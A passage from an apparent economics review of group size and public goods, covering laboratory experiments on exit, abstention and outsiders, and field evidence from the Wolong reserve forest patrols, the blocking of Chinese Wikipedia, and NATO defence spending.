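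The exit version worked because people withdrew to punish partners who gave less than they did. If one player contributes 10 tokens and the other 8, the first earns 66 points and the second 72. If the first then withdraws, the first loses 5 points and the second loses 11. Subjects who had given more than their partner withdrew in 80 per cent of cases, while those who had given the same or less stayed in 90 per cent.

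The threat of withdrawal raised offers more than it raised provision. In 76 per cent of pairs at least one person withdrew, so those pairs' contributions produced nothing. Even if every remaining pair had contributed all its tokens, the group projects would have received only 24 per cent of the total, compared with 22 per cent in the compulsory game. Average earnings would have been at most 65.6 points, against 64.4 in the compulsory game. In a single encounter, the threat wastes potential gains because people carry it out so often. Partners who meet again might learn to avoid withdrawing.

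Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015), in *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options*, studied a public goods game in which people had a regular partner and could leave for an outside option. They could observe the partner's contributions only imperfectly. People left to punish failures, intending to return later. But Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that lower barriers to leaving made people pursue their immediate interest instead of investing in high contributions over the long term.

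### Moving between groups that can crowd

In the abstention cycle, people leave for an income of their own. They may also leave for another group, and it then matters who controls entry. In *Coming and going*, Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2009) let subjects form groups to provide a public good. The good was excludable, so people outside a group received none of its benefit, and congestible, so a group could be too large as well as too small. Under the first of three rules, anyone could enter or leave any group. Under the second, a newcomer needed the members' consent to join, and under the third, a member needed consent to leave.

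Restricted entry, which let members refuse newcomers, worked best of the three rules. Under it, members contributed more at a given group size. Groups also suffered less from crowding and came closer to the best size at a given average contribution. Some people, but not all, earned more on average than under the other two rules.

The benefit of restricting entry depends on congestion. Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation*, compared the same three rules in a companion experiment. Reviewing both experiments, Robbett (2015), in *Community dynamics in the lab*, notes that subjects often voted to keep people out even when the good was undivided and a larger group would have served them better. Contributions rose, but cooperative people earned less. In the running example, three contributors to an undivided good net 0.8 each. If they turn away two people who would also have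 contributed, they give up a payoff of 2 each.

Robbett's own experiment tested where people would go when no one could be refused entry. Nine people could move among six locations for 65 rounds, with 25 units to spend each round. A location's good benefited only the people there. Five of the nine valued the good highly, and the other four got back only 0.15 for each unit anyone contributed. Moving cost 5 or 15 units, depending on the location. In half of the sessions, the good was congestible for the people who valued it highly, and their MPCR fell from 0.92 in a pair to 0.68 in a group of five and 0.36 in a group of nine. In the other half, their MPCR stayed at 0.8 in any group of two or more.

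| | Congestible good | Undivided good |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person moved in a given round | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| Average community size | about 4 | about 7 |
| Average contribution of people with high returns | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Average contribution of people with low returns | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Share of the possible gain that people achieved | 19% | 21% |

Congestion did not change contributions much, but it nearly doubled the number of moves. People with high returns settled empty locations and contributed there. Other people with high returns followed, then people with low returns arrived, contributions fell, and the founders moved on. People with high returns made 128 of the 145 moves into empty locations in the congestible sessions. They had reason to leave. If a community has contributed 50 units, a new resident who contributes nothing gains 7.5 and reduces the earnings of each of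 the five high-return residents by 4, or 20 in total.

The chase continued, more slowly, when the good was non-congestible, so that newcomers did not reduce anyone's benefit. Leaving was then usually a mistake. Among people with high returns, each extra move was associated with total earnings 92 units lower, almost four times what a person could spend in a round. Robbett infers that people dislike living with free riders even when free riders do them no harm. Leaving may also have put some pressure on those who stayed to contribute. When a community of all nine broke up and later re-formed, its total contributions rose from 49 units in the last round before the break to 66.5 in the first round after it.

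The higher moving cost had some of the same effects as a membership vote. People contributed an average of 11.7 units in the expensive locations and 5.8 in the cheap ones, and when the good was congestible, mostly people with high returns moved to the expensive locations. But the expensive communities lasted no longer than the cheap ones. A fee discourages people who gain little from the good, but it doesn't stop those who gain a lot from free-riding.

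### When those who opt out keep the benefit

In all of these experiments, people who left gave up the good, but in McEvoy's *Not It* those who opted out could still benefit from it. In groups of ten, each person had 60 seconds to join a coalition or opt out, and could see how many others had already made each choice. If enough people joined, each member paid a cost, and each of the ten, member or not, received 3 experimental dollars per member. If too few joined, nobody paid and everyone kept 8 experimental dollars.

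The theory of stable coalitions implies that the smallest coalition that benefits its members will form. When people choose in sequence, it also implies that they will race to opt out, because the last to decide must then join or lose the good. McEvoy ran one version in which membership cost $7 and another in which it cost $15.08. In each version, members earned that much less than non-members.

| | Gap of 7 | Gap of 15.08 |
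|---|---|---|
| Members needed | 3 | 6 |
| Each member earns in a coalition of that size | 10 | 10.92 |
| Each non-member earns | 17 | 26 |
| Trials in which a coalition formed | 96% | 62% |
| Average membership when one formed | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Coalitions with exactly the minimum membership | 30% | 88% |

With the small gap, most of the first four people to decide joined, and most of the last six opted out. People who wanted to free ride seem to have waited for others to fill the places. With the large gap, at least half of the people in each of the first four positions opted out, and coalitions seldom grew beyond the minimum. But groups followed the exact predicted order in only 4 of 52 trials with the large gap and never with the small one.

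McEvoy cannot say which change caused the difference, since the cost, the number of members needed and the payoff gap all rose together. When the gap was large and coalitions failed, someone whose decision would have completed a coalition of six stood to gain 2.92 by joining. Refusing meant giving up that gain, but it also lowered the payoff of each of the four people who had already opted out by 18. McEvoy suggests that some subjects may have refused for this reason.

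Other experiments found the same spiteful motive where the amount of the good can vary. Nosenzo and Tufano describe work by Cason, Saijo and Yamato in which people could commit in advance to contributing nothing and still enjoy whatever the others provided. There was less free-riding over time than theory predicts, mostly because those who took part deliberately contributed less than was best for themselves to hurt those who had opted out.

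A participant can spite someone who stays out by providing less of the good, and lose less by it than that person does. In Saijo and Yamato's two-person example, if the first person stays out, the second does best by providing 3 units. Providing 1.8 instead lowers the second person's satisfaction by 0.33 and the first's by 1.02. The first person then gets about 4.18 from staying out, slightly less than the 4.22 from taking part. The theory in which participation collapses assumes that nobody will cut their provision out of spite.

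### How people judge and fine abstainers

Anger at abstainers makes sense if they are going to enjoy the good. Delton, Nemirow and colleagues, in *Merely Opting Out of a Public Good Is Moralized*, asked whether people condemn abstainers before they have taken anything. In one of nine studies, 107 undergraduates read about students who planned a car wash to raise money for a hiking trip. In one version the money would pay for expenses shared by all the hikers, and in the other only those who worked at the car wash would divide it. Some of the students in the story said they would not help, but the car wash had not yet happened, so nobody had received any money.

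Delton and colleagues used ratings of moral wrongness, a test of unconscious associations and a game in which people could pay to punish. Across the studies, which included a sample of almost 1,000 adults representative of the United States, people judged those who opted out more harshly when the good was open to everyone. If they had only disliked selfishness or nonconformity, they should have condemned refusal just as much when the benefit went only to contributors. Delton and colleagues argue that condemning an innocent person is usually a minor mistake, while failing to spot a free rider can ruin a joint effort, so people tend to condemn too readily. People may therefore still blame an abstainer who never intends to use the good.

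Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023), in *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment*, combined optional participation with fines. They took a mobile laboratory to several Italian towns and recruited 236 people, about a third of them students. People played in groups of four and had 40 tokens each. The project doubled the contributions and divided them among those who joined, while abstainers kept their 40 tokens and got nothing from the project. In some games people could also pay 4 or 8 tokens to fine someone three times that amount, and abstainers could both impose and receive fines. Despite the paper's title, contributions were highest when people could fine and nobody could abstain.

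| Average contribution out of 40 tokens | Optional, participants only | Optional, counting abstainers as 0 | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fines | 25.9 | 24.1 | 25.3 |
| With fines | 26.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 |

Pancotto and colleagues compare contributions in the compulsory games with those of people who chose to join the optional games, which makes the advantage of compulsion look small. With fines, the advantage is 1.2 tokens on that basis, but 5.4 if abstainers count as contributing nothing. Fines led some people to abstain. Of the 176 people who played both optional games, 12 abstained without fines and 32 with them. Everyone played the optional game with fines before the compulsory one, so practice may account for part of the difference.

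The result does not contradict the models in which exit helps punishers, because the game lacked two conditions that those models need. First, abstainers had no side income, so they earned the same as free riders in a group where nobody contributed and could not displace them. Second, the multiplier was 2, so a contributor in a pair only broke even, and contributors gained no advantage in small groups.

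Researchers dispute whether abstainers punish contributors, as many do in Rand and Nowak's model. In the Italian games, abstainers spent very little on fines of any kind, and people who contributed little did most of the fining of full contributors. The abstainers contributed less than the others when Pancotto and colleagues made them play, but still gave 20.8 tokens without fines and 23.9 with them. They seem mainly to have wanted to avoid the interaction. García and Traulsen found that contributing can prevail when free riders punish contributors and abstainers do not.

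High contributors fined abstainers about as heavily as they fined people who joined and gave little, although the abstainers had taken nothing from the project. In the 2007 model of Hauert and colleagues, punishers normally fine only free riders. In a variant where they also fine abstainers, a lone punisher among abstainers has to pay to fine everyone else in the group, and punishment seldom spreads.

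## Experiments in which the group's good helps or harms outsiders who cannot join

The abstainers in the previous experiments had chosen to stay out. Many people whom a group's project affects never get that choice. A city that subsidises its opera house also benefits visitors who pay no local taxes, and a town that puts a landfill near its boundary may pollute its neighbours' groundwater. Engel and Rockenbach (2014), in *Give Everybody a Voice!*, give these examples and study such outsiders in a public goods game. Four members have 20 tokens each and can contribute 0, 10 or 20 of them. Three outsiders also have 20 tokens each but make no decisions. If the members contribute G tokens in total, the payoffs are:

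- member who contributes g: 20 − g + 0.4 × G
- outsider: 20 + b × G

The spillover b is 0.2 in one version, 0 in another and −0.2 in a third. It does not enter members' payoffs, and outsiders do not crowd the good, so a member loses 0.6 on every token contributed whether the project helps outsiders, harms them or has no effect on them. Members who care only about their own earnings therefore contribute nothing in any version. When contributions differ between versions, at least some members must care about something else or expect other members to.

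The table shows how several motives would change contributions, compared with a project that leaves outsiders unaffected.

| What members care about | Outsiders gain | Outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings only | No change | No change |
| Total earnings of everyone | More | Less |
| Not earning less than outsiders | Less | No change or more |
| Not earning more than outsiders | More | Less |
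| Fellow members' earnings only | No change | No change |

Economists call the third and fourth motives inequity aversion. The last is a form of parochial loyalty, which might even raise contributions when the project harms outsiders. Delaney and Jacobson (2013), in *Those Outsiders*, cite experiments on conflict between groups in which people contributed more to their own group when doing so harmed another.

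### Falling behind the people one helps

An earlier experiment, Engel and Rockenbach's *We Are Not Alone* (2009), varied the outsiders' starting money as well as the spillover. Members could start richer than the outsiders, poorer or equally rich, and the project was worthwhile overall in every case. According to the paper's latest version, from 2011, both helpful and harmful spillovers lowered contributions whenever members risked earning less than the outsiders. Contributions also fell somewhat when outsiders were present but unaffected by the project. The exception, as Delaney and Jacobson describe the results, was when the starting money ensured that members could not end up behind the outsiders.

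In the original abstract, which the 2011 wording replaced, Engel and Rockenbach reported that spillovers had almost no effect unless the members had an explicit norm about how much to give. Once a group had formed such a norm, spillovers of either kind lowered contributions.

The 2014 experiment shows a pattern much like the one in the original abstract. Groups of seven played ten rounds, and then all seven members took a non-binding vote on how much members should contribute in the next ten. Nobody knew yet who would be a member and who an outsider in those rounds. Each version had nine groups. The averages below follow from the regression that Engel and Rockenbach fitted to the contributions.

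| Effect of each token on each outsider | Contributed before the vote | Contributed after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.2 | 30% | 33% |
| None | 32% | 48% |
| Loss of 0.2 | 36% | 23% |

Before the vote, the differences between versions were not statistically significant, although with only nine groups per version the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The vote raised contributions when outsiders were unaffected, lowered them when outsiders lost, and made little difference when outsiders gained. In nine other groups that restarted without voting, contributions rose by only about half a token, so the restart alone does not explain the rise after the vote.

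The weak response when outsiders gained is surprising, because high contributions benefit everyone in that version. Six of the nine groups voted for the full 20 tokens, the same number as when outsiders were unaffected, but members followed the vote less closely, perhaps because of the payoffs.

| Members who contribute 20 | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Outsider who gains | Unaffected outsider | Outsider who loses |
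|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 36 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 24 | 20 | 16 |

With a helpful spillover, members earn less than outsiders even when everyone contributes in full (32 points against 36), although Engel and Rockenbach write that one free rider is enough to put contributors behind. When outsiders are unaffected, contributors earn less than them only if at least two members free-ride. In the second half of the experiment, members gave about 0.24 tokens less, relative to the agreed amount, for each point less than the outsiders they had earned in the previous round. A contributor who had earned 24 while the outsiders earned 32 would give about 2 tokens less than one who had earned the same as them.

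This explanation does not work for the harmful spillover, because a member who contributes 20 earns less than those outsiders only if the other members contribute almost nothing. Concern for total earnings does not work either, because Engel and Rockenbach chose the numbers so that the members' gains exactly equal the outsiders' losses. That leaves reluctance to profit at the outsiders' expense, or respect for the vote. Only one of the nine groups voted for 20 tokens, and people who had been outsiders in the first half were more likely to vote for 0. The two kinds of spillover thus seem to have held contributions down for different reasons.

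Blanco, Haller and Walker (2016), in *Provision of environmental public goods*, review an experiment by Bland and Nikiforakis in which two players had to coordinate. The players coordinated less well when their choices affected a third person, whether the choices helped or harmed that person. Bland and Nikiforakis attribute this to each player's uncertainty about how much the other cared about the third person.

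### Harm to people in another room

Delaney and Jacobson made the harm much larger. Their groups had four members with 20 tokens each. A token was worth 2 cents to a member who kept it, and 1 cent to each of the four members if contributed. Each contributed token also took 3 cents from each of two outsiders. The members together made a net gain of 2 cents from it and the outsiders lost 6, so any contribution made the six people poorer overall.

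The 236 subjects, at Georgia State University, played eight rounds with outsiders and eight without. In some sessions the outsiders were members of other groups in the same session. In others they sat in a separate room and filled in a survey for a fixed payment, which the members' contributions reduced. The last two columns come from sessions in which members took turns, one at a time, earning 3 cents from each token instead of 1.

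| Outsiders | Equal returns: average contribution | Rotating returns: favoured member | Rotating returns: other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 93% | 36% |
| From the same session | 25% | 83% | 36% |
| In another room | 43% | 85% | 32% |

With equal returns, the presence of outsiders from the same session reduced members' contributions by almost half, while outsiders in another room had no significant effect. At the contribution level with outsiders in another room, each member gained about $1.40 over eight rounds and each outsider lost about $8.30. Members who cared about total earnings should not have contributed, nor should members who disliked earning more than others, unless they believed that the outsiders started out much richer. Delaney and Jacobson suggest that parochial altruism may explain the result.

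They say the two kinds of outsider differ in contact, but the subjects were anonymous in both cases. In one version, half of the people in each group also served as outsiders for another group, and nobody learned who they were until the end. If everyone in a session contributed one more token, each person would gain 2 cents from their own group and have an even chance of losing 12 cents to another, for an average loss of 4 cents. Subjects who asked themselves what would happen if everybody behaved as they did would therefore have held back. Members whose outsiders sat in another room did not have this reason to hold back, since they could not be outsiders themselves.

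The comparison between the two kinds of outsider is also less reliable than it looks from the averages. Only ten groups with equal returns had outsiders in another room, and the difference is no longer significant if the analysis uses only the first eight rounds each subject played.

When the favoured position rotated, the ordinary members did not hold back for the sake of outsiders, even those from the same session. Members in the favoured position could see who had contributed, and they later repaid those who had. With outsiders from the same session, members gave 41 per cent of their tokens when the favoured member had been generous to them and 29 per cent otherwise. Delaney and Jacobson estimate that a token given to a favoured member brought back 0.91 tokens when the giver's turn came. Each returned token was worth 3 cents to the giver, so the favour earned about 2.7 cents at a net cost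 of 1 cent. Members could therefore profit from helping one another, whether or not they felt any loyalty, but outsiders had no way to return a favour.

Two related experiments used a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation harmed outsiders. In one, which Delaney and Jacobson describe, cooperating took money from a charity. Players cooperated more when they could talk to each other and when they thought the charity was less deserving. In the other, by Engel and Zhurakhovska, cooperation fell as the harm to a passive third person grew.

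### Outsiders who can pay

People who benefit from a good they cannot help produce may still be able to pay those who can. In many conservation programmes, for example, distant beneficiaries pay farmers to look after forests or soil. Blanco and colleagues tested this with 208 people in Innsbruck, in groups of four members and four outsiders. Everyone had 100 units per round, and each unit a member contributed returned 0.4 to each of the eight people.

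The outsiders could do nothing for the first five rounds. For the next ten, they remained passive in some groups, while in others they could make unconditional donations, which the four members shared equally. In a third set of groups, the donations were conditional. For each unit the members contributed, they received one unit from the pool of donations, shared equally among them, until the pool ran out. Any money left over went back to the outsiders.

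| | Passive outsiders | Free donations | Conditional donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' average contribution, rounds 6–15 | 24.6% | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Outsiders' average donation, round 6 | – | 30% | 38% |
| Members who contributed nothing, round 6 | – | 25% | 25% |
| Members who contributed nothing, by the end | – | 63% | 47% |
| Outsiders who gave nothing, round 6 | – | 17% | 17% |
| Outsiders who gave nothing, by the end | – | 66% | 64% |

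The outsiders paid, but members contributed about 10 percentage points less than when nobody could pay them. This gap is only moderately certain because each version had just eight or nine groups. In a regression that allows for repeated decisions by the same person, the p-values are 0.05 for free donations and 0.03 for conditional ones.

Members contributed so little that they collected only 69 per cent of the conditional donations outsiders offered. These donations should have done better than free ones, because they raised a member's return on a contributed unit from 0.4 to 0.65 as long as money remained in the pool.

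Members responded only weakly to outsiders' generosity. When the average outsider offered one more unit, the average member contributed about a third of a unit more. If each of the four outsiders gave one more unit freely, the members would together contribute about 1.3 units more, and each outsider would get back only about 0.5. Outsiders, in turn, gave about a quarter of a unit more when members had contributed one unit more on average in the previous round. Each side responded to the other's gifts with smaller ones, so contributions and donations declined.

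The result does not fit the idea that members hold back mainly because they dislike earning less than outsiders. If every member contributes 30 and outsiders donate nothing, each member earns 118 and each outsider 148. If each outsider then donates 30, members earn 148 and outsiders 118. Donations as large as those in round 6 could reverse the gap, so members who gave little because of it should then have given more.

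Outsiders had earned about 25 per cent more than members over the first five rounds, and Blanco and colleagues suspected that the members resented this head start. To test this, they ran six more groups in which outsiders could donate freely from the first round. Contributions and donations were no different from those in the original groups with free donations, so the head start was probably not the main cause. The cause could still be the earnings gap that can open in any round when members contribute more than outsiders donate.

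Disappointment with the outsiders' donations does not explain the low contributions either. The first donations were larger than members had expected, and although later ones fell short, the shortfall did not predict how much members gave. When outsiders were passive, members gave more if the other members had given more in the previous round, as people usually do in public goods games. When outsiders could donate, members seemed to follow the outsiders' generosity instead, and its decline may help explain the low contributions.

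Another possible cause is the equal division of the donations, which rewards a free rider as much as a contributor. A later paper, *Donations to increase productivity in public good production* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2023), reports that in other repeated experiments by the same team, donations raised contributions significantly when each member's share depended on how much that member had contributed relative to the others. Suppose that four members each contribute 30 and divide 120 units of donations in proportion to their contributions. Contributing one more unit then brings a member 0.75 from the donations and 0.4 from the good, or 1.15 in total. A member who cares only about money would contribute it, so donations can raise contributions under this rule even if members don't care about the outsiders.

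### Donations that make the good more productive

Donors often pay for things that make local work more effective, such as a school building or an irrigation channel. In the follow-up, outsiders' donations could raise the MPCR from 0.4 to as much as 0.8 for both members and outsiders. The full increase required the four outsiders to give 100 of their combined 400 units. In one version, the MPCR stayed at 0.4 until they gave that much, and they got their money back if they fell short. In the other, it rose steadily with each unit they gave. In the control groups, the experimenters set the MPCR at 0.4 or 0.8, and donations went to the members as money. In these versions, 968 people took part online in groups of four members and four outsiders, and each made a single decision. Another 312 people played with passive outsiders.

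An outsider who pays a quarter of the 100 units recovers the payment if the members contribute at least 62.5 of their 400 units, or about 16 per cent. In most groups the outsiders gave enough to raise the MPCR. They offered more than outsiders in the control groups whose MPCR was already high, and they offered more under the all-or-nothing rule than under the gradual one.

Struwe and colleagues had predicted that members would reward the outsiders for raising the MPCR by contributing more than when the experimenters set the same MPCR. Members contributed no more than in that case, and no more than members who received no donations at the same MPCR.

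This is weaker evidence of ingratitude than it might appear. In one-shot games without outsiders, Struwe and colleagues found that people gave about the same at an MPCR of 0.4 as at 0.8. If people who decide only once barely notice the size of the return, they may not notice who paid to increase it either. In repeated games, a higher MPCR usually raises contributions, so outsiders who paid for it might do better.

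### Telling inequity aversion from loyalty

Neither loyalty to fellow members nor dislike of falling behind outsiders explains all the results. Loyalty explains why people kept contributing while strangers in another room lost several dollars each. It does not explain why contributions after the vote were lower when outsiders gained than when they were unaffected, since a member who cares only about the group should treat the two cases alike. Dislike of falling behind explains that difference and why the outsiders' starting money mattered in *We Are Not Alone*, but not why members who received donations gave less.

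The results may conflict partly because members saw different information. In Engel and Rockenbach's 2014 experiment, members saw the outsiders' earnings after every round. In Delaney and Jacobson's experiment, they saw only the outsiders' loss per token, so they had to guess how well off the outsiders were. People may compare themselves with outsiders only when they can see what the outsiders earn.

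Gallier, Goeschl and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling up?*, raise the related possibility that narrow concern for local outcomes could undermine a larger, more efficient public good. Such behaviour could look like envy if people outside the neighbourhood are also better off.

A single experiment could separate the motives by independently varying the outsiders' starting money and their tie to the members. It could use the 2014 game with a helpful spillover of 0.2 and give the outsiders either 20 tokens or none. A member who contributes everything always ends up with less than the outsiders if they start with 20 tokens. If the outsiders start with none, no member ends up with less than they do, whatever the others contribute. The members' payoffs are the same in both cases.

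The second variation would keep the payoffs the same and change who the outsiders are. Subjects would first work in teams on an unrelated task. The outsiders would then come either from the members' own team or from another one. Everyone would learn their role before the first round and keep it, which would remove the uncertainty about roles in Delaney and Jacobson's design. Members would see the outsiders' earnings after every round.

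| | Outsiders start with none instead of 20 | Outsiders come from the members' own team |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Contributions rise | No change |
| Loyalty to one's own team | No change | Contributions rise |
| People compare themselves mainly with their own team | Contributions rise, mostly if the outsiders are teammates | Contributions fall if the outsiders start with 20 |

The last row mixes the two motives, and only an experiment that varies both things at once could detect it. Such an experiment would need many more than nine groups in each version, because in the 2014 experiment the gap after the vote between helpful and neutral spillovers was 15 percentage points, and comparing the groups directly still gave a p-value of 0.06.

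## Field evidence from commons, Wikipedia and alliances

Outside the laboratory, a reserve administration, a censor or a treaty may change the size of a group, but other things usually change at the same time. Well-known results come from three settings: forests that villagers guard, which are a common-pool resource; Wikipedia, which is non-congestible and open to all; and military alliances. An alliance provides some protection that its members share without loss and some that thins as they spread it over more territory. Allies who spend little receive both kinds.

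### Guarding a shared forest

When one villager fells a tree, nobody else can use it, but a patrol that deters illegal loggers benefits everyone with a stake in the forest, including those who don't take part. Villagers can therefore free-ride in two ways, by cutting too much and by leaving the patrols to others.

Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal (2001) studied the second problem in the Kumaon Himalaya in India, where village councils manage forests and hire guards. They argued that medium-sized groups are best at paying for guards. If a guard costs 600 a year, ten households would have to pay 60 each and sixty households only 10 each, but it is harder to collect from sixty households and to keep them all out of the forest. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, accept that medium-sized groups do best but object that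 earlier work plotted collective action against group size without controlling for other factors.

Their own evidence comes from Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, China, home to about 4,900 people and about a tenth of the world's wild giant pandas. In 2001 the reserve began to pay some 1,100 households to watch for illegal logging. Its administration first wanted to give each household its own parcel, but found it too hard to draw boundaries for so many small parcels. Instead, it used rivers, ridges and valleys as boundaries and assigned the resulting parcels to groups of 1 to 16 households. Households could not choose their parcel or their partners, so the results do not simply reflect cooperative people choosing groups of a certain size.

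If the administration finds illegal logging in a parcel, every household in the group loses part of its payment, unless the group has reported the culprit. A patrol thus protects the payments of all members. But larger groups received larger parcels, roughly in proportion to their size, so a day's patrol covers a smaller share of the parcel. A day's patrol therefore protects a household's own payment less in a group of ten than in a pair. In this respect the patrols resemble the divided good of the running example.

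Yang and colleagues interviewed 156 households about their patrols in 2007 and used satellite maps to measure the change in forest cover on 151 parcels between 2001 and 2007. Patrolling per household was highest in groups of eight or nine, at 9.2 working days a year. Forest cover grew most on parcels with nine households, by 15.8 percentage points.

The best size is not sharply defined. On Yang and colleagues' fitted curve, parcels with five or thirteen households gained about 14 points, those with sixteen about 11 and those with a single household about 9. Forest grew back at every group size, and much of the gain probably came from the logging ban and from the timber checkpoints at both ends of the only main road. Few parcels had very large groups, but the result holds without the two largest groups.

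To explain the peak, Yang and colleagues asked 113 households in groups of two or more whether they patrolled and whether their group punished members who did not, for example by docking their payment or condemning them openly. They estimate that each additional household raises the probability of free-riding by 15 per cent but also strengthens enforcement within the group by 10 per cent, and that strong enforcement reduces free-riding by 52 per cent. They suggest people in larger groups have more relationships to lose by shirking.

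These estimates support the existence of two opposing forces but don't explain why the peak falls at eight or nine households. Multiplying the two enforcement effects gives a reduction in free-riding of about 5 per cent for each additional household, which offsets only a third of the direct increase of 15 per cent. Free-riding therefore rises by the same amount with every household added, so a model of this kind cannot produce a rise followed by a fall. Yang and colleagues say the balance between the forces would have to shift with group size, which is plausible, but they did not estimate that shift.

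Something else must explain why households in groups of eight patrolled more than those in very small groups. Yang and colleagues mention that small groups may lack spare labour. Travel is another possible reason, because the reserve gave remote parcels, with slightly higher payments, to larger groups, and the measure of patrolling includes the journey. Yang and colleagues found that distance and payment each had a linear relationship with patrolling, so neither could produce the whole pattern, though distance could still account for part of the rise.

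Patrol days may also miss some contributions. Households with strong ties to local leaders patrolled 54 per cent less than others. Yang and colleagues, who had worked in the reserve for years, think these households' reputation deterred loggers without patrols, and knew of no case in which officials had overlooked illegal logging. If they are right, patrolling less was not necessarily free-riding.

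The dilemma at Wolong was fairly mild. A household could earn up to about 1,000 yuan a year from the scheme, and a day's labour was worth about 50 yuan, so 9.2 days of patrolling cost less than half the maximum payment. The administration also inspected parcels twice a year and paid cash to anyone who reported illegal logging. Villages without outside money or inspectors might have a different best group size, or no clear best size.

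### When Chinese Wikipedia lost its readers in mainland China

An encyclopedia article stays just as useful however many people read it, and people can read it without contributing. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked access to Wikipedia from the mainland. Contributors outside the mainland, including those in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, could still read and edit the Chinese-language edition, but they lost many of their readers and fellow writers.

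Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that contributors outside the block cut their contributions by 42.8 per cent on average. Chamberlin's income effect implies that they would have written more if they cared only about having a good encyclopedia to use.

Zhang and Zhu explain this by social benefits, which people get from the act of contributing and which grow with the amount they contribute and the size of the group. In an invented example, a writer's first hour of work in a week takes 0.1 units of effort, the second 0.2, and so on. Each hour gives the writer a benefit equivalent to 0.2 units from the improved encyclopedia, plus 0.2 in satisfaction for every thousand readers. With 4,000 readers, each hour brings 1.0, so the writer works ten hours. With 2,000 readers, each hour brings 0.6, so the writer works six, a fall of 40 per cent. The number of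 readers matters even though they do not crowd one another, because the writer enjoys being useful to them or known among them.

Cornes and Sandler described this case in theory, where a contribution also brings the giver a private benefit. Here that benefit depends on audience size, so Olson's argument about large groups fails even though nobody pays or forces anyone to write. Consistent with this account, Zhang and Zhu found that contributors who placed more value on social benefits cut back more.

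The block is unusually good evidence because the contributors outside the mainland did not cause it. Comparing large and small language editions would give much weaker evidence, since a popular edition attracts both more readers and keener writers. The main weakness of the block as evidence is that it happened only once and affected everyone on the same date, so other events that autumn could affect the comparison. To check for a seasonal dip, Zhang and Zhu also examined the four weeks before 19 October and the four weeks after 31 October in 2003 and 2004. They looked separately at new articles in case contributions had fallen mainly because writers lost the mainlanders they had been arguing with over controversial articles.

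Other explanations are possible. The block removed readers and writers together, so it is unclear whether contributors missed an audience or missed colleagues. People who mostly correct and extend others' articles have less to do when fewer articles are started, whether or not they care about recognition. The block may also have made contributors, probably especially those most attached to the community, doubt that the Chinese edition had a future. Each of these can lower contributions when a group shrinks, even if the good is not congestible.

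### NATO and the spending of its larger members

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance of the United States, Canada and many European countries, commits its members to one another's defence. If the alliance deters attacks on all its members, each benefits from the others' spending. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that larger members will then bear a disproportionately large share of the cost. A larger country places a higher total value on the alliance's forces, so it keeps adding to them after its smaller allies have stopped.

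The satisfaction formula from the earlier example, the square root of private consumption plus the square root of the collective good, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two countries have budgets of 16 and 12. Alone, each would spend half its budget on defence. As allies, the larger spends 6.7, or 42 per cent of its budget, and the smaller spends 2.7, or 22 per cent. If the larger country's budget is 24 instead of 16, it spends 12 and the smaller spends nothing.

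Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction on the 14 NATO countries with significant military spending in 1964. The table shows eight of them.

| Country | National income, billions of dollars | Defence spending, share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0% |
| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0% |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1% |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7% |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8% |
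| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7% |

They ranked the countries by income and by the share of income spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test, and the result held when they took income per head into account.

With only 14 countries, the result depends heavily on a few of them. The correlation falls to 0.36 and is no longer significant without the United States, and it rises to 0.73 without Portugal. Portugal was then fighting an independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser mention it as a country whose forces also served its own purposes. They argue that such private benefits spread the burden more evenly, so allies who distrust one another may together maintain larger forces than close friends would.

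The share of income a country spends on defence is also a rough measure of what it contributes to an alliance. European governments have long pointed out that much American spending serves interests outside Europe. If the United States would have bought the forces this spending pays for anyway, the figures overstate what it paid on its allies' behalf.

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that a large country in an alliance would achieve little by threatening to withdraw its protection unless its allies paid more. The large country values the forces most, so it would lose most by withholding them, and the fall of an ally would strengthen the common enemy. The treaty also binds members to help one another without fixing what each must spend. This reasoning illustrates Olson's expectation, noted in *Type of Goods and Collective Action*, that bargaining is less intense in groups that share an undivided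 good.

### Forces stretched over a longer border

Olson and Zeckhauser treated defence as a good that an alliance's new members can share at almost no cost to the old ones. They qualified this in a footnote, because in actual fighting, unlike deterrence, extra territory normally needs extra forces. Todd Sandler developed the point in 1977, and in 1980 he and John Forbes compared what NATO's members paid with what they gained.

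Sandler and Murdoch (2000) explain in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* that nuclear deterrence is non-congestible, because a missile that deters an attack on three countries can deter an attack on fifteen, provided that the enemy believes the threat. Deterrence is also hard to withhold from an ally. During the Cold War, many American soldiers lived in West Germany with their families, so an attack there would almost certainly have drawn in the United States.

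Troops on a border are much more congestible than nuclear deterrence. Suppose an alliance has 300,000 troops on an exposed border of 1,000 km, or 300 per km. A new member adds 500 km of border and no troops. If the alliance defends the whole line evenly, the density falls to 200 per km, and the new member would have to bring 150,000 troops to restore it. Sandler and Murdoch call this drop in density force thinning. Border length takes the place of the number of users in Brueckner's formula, with an exponent close to 0 for nuclear deterrence and close to 1 for troops on the border. Commanders can also decide where to send troops, so an alliance can partly exclude a member from this protection.

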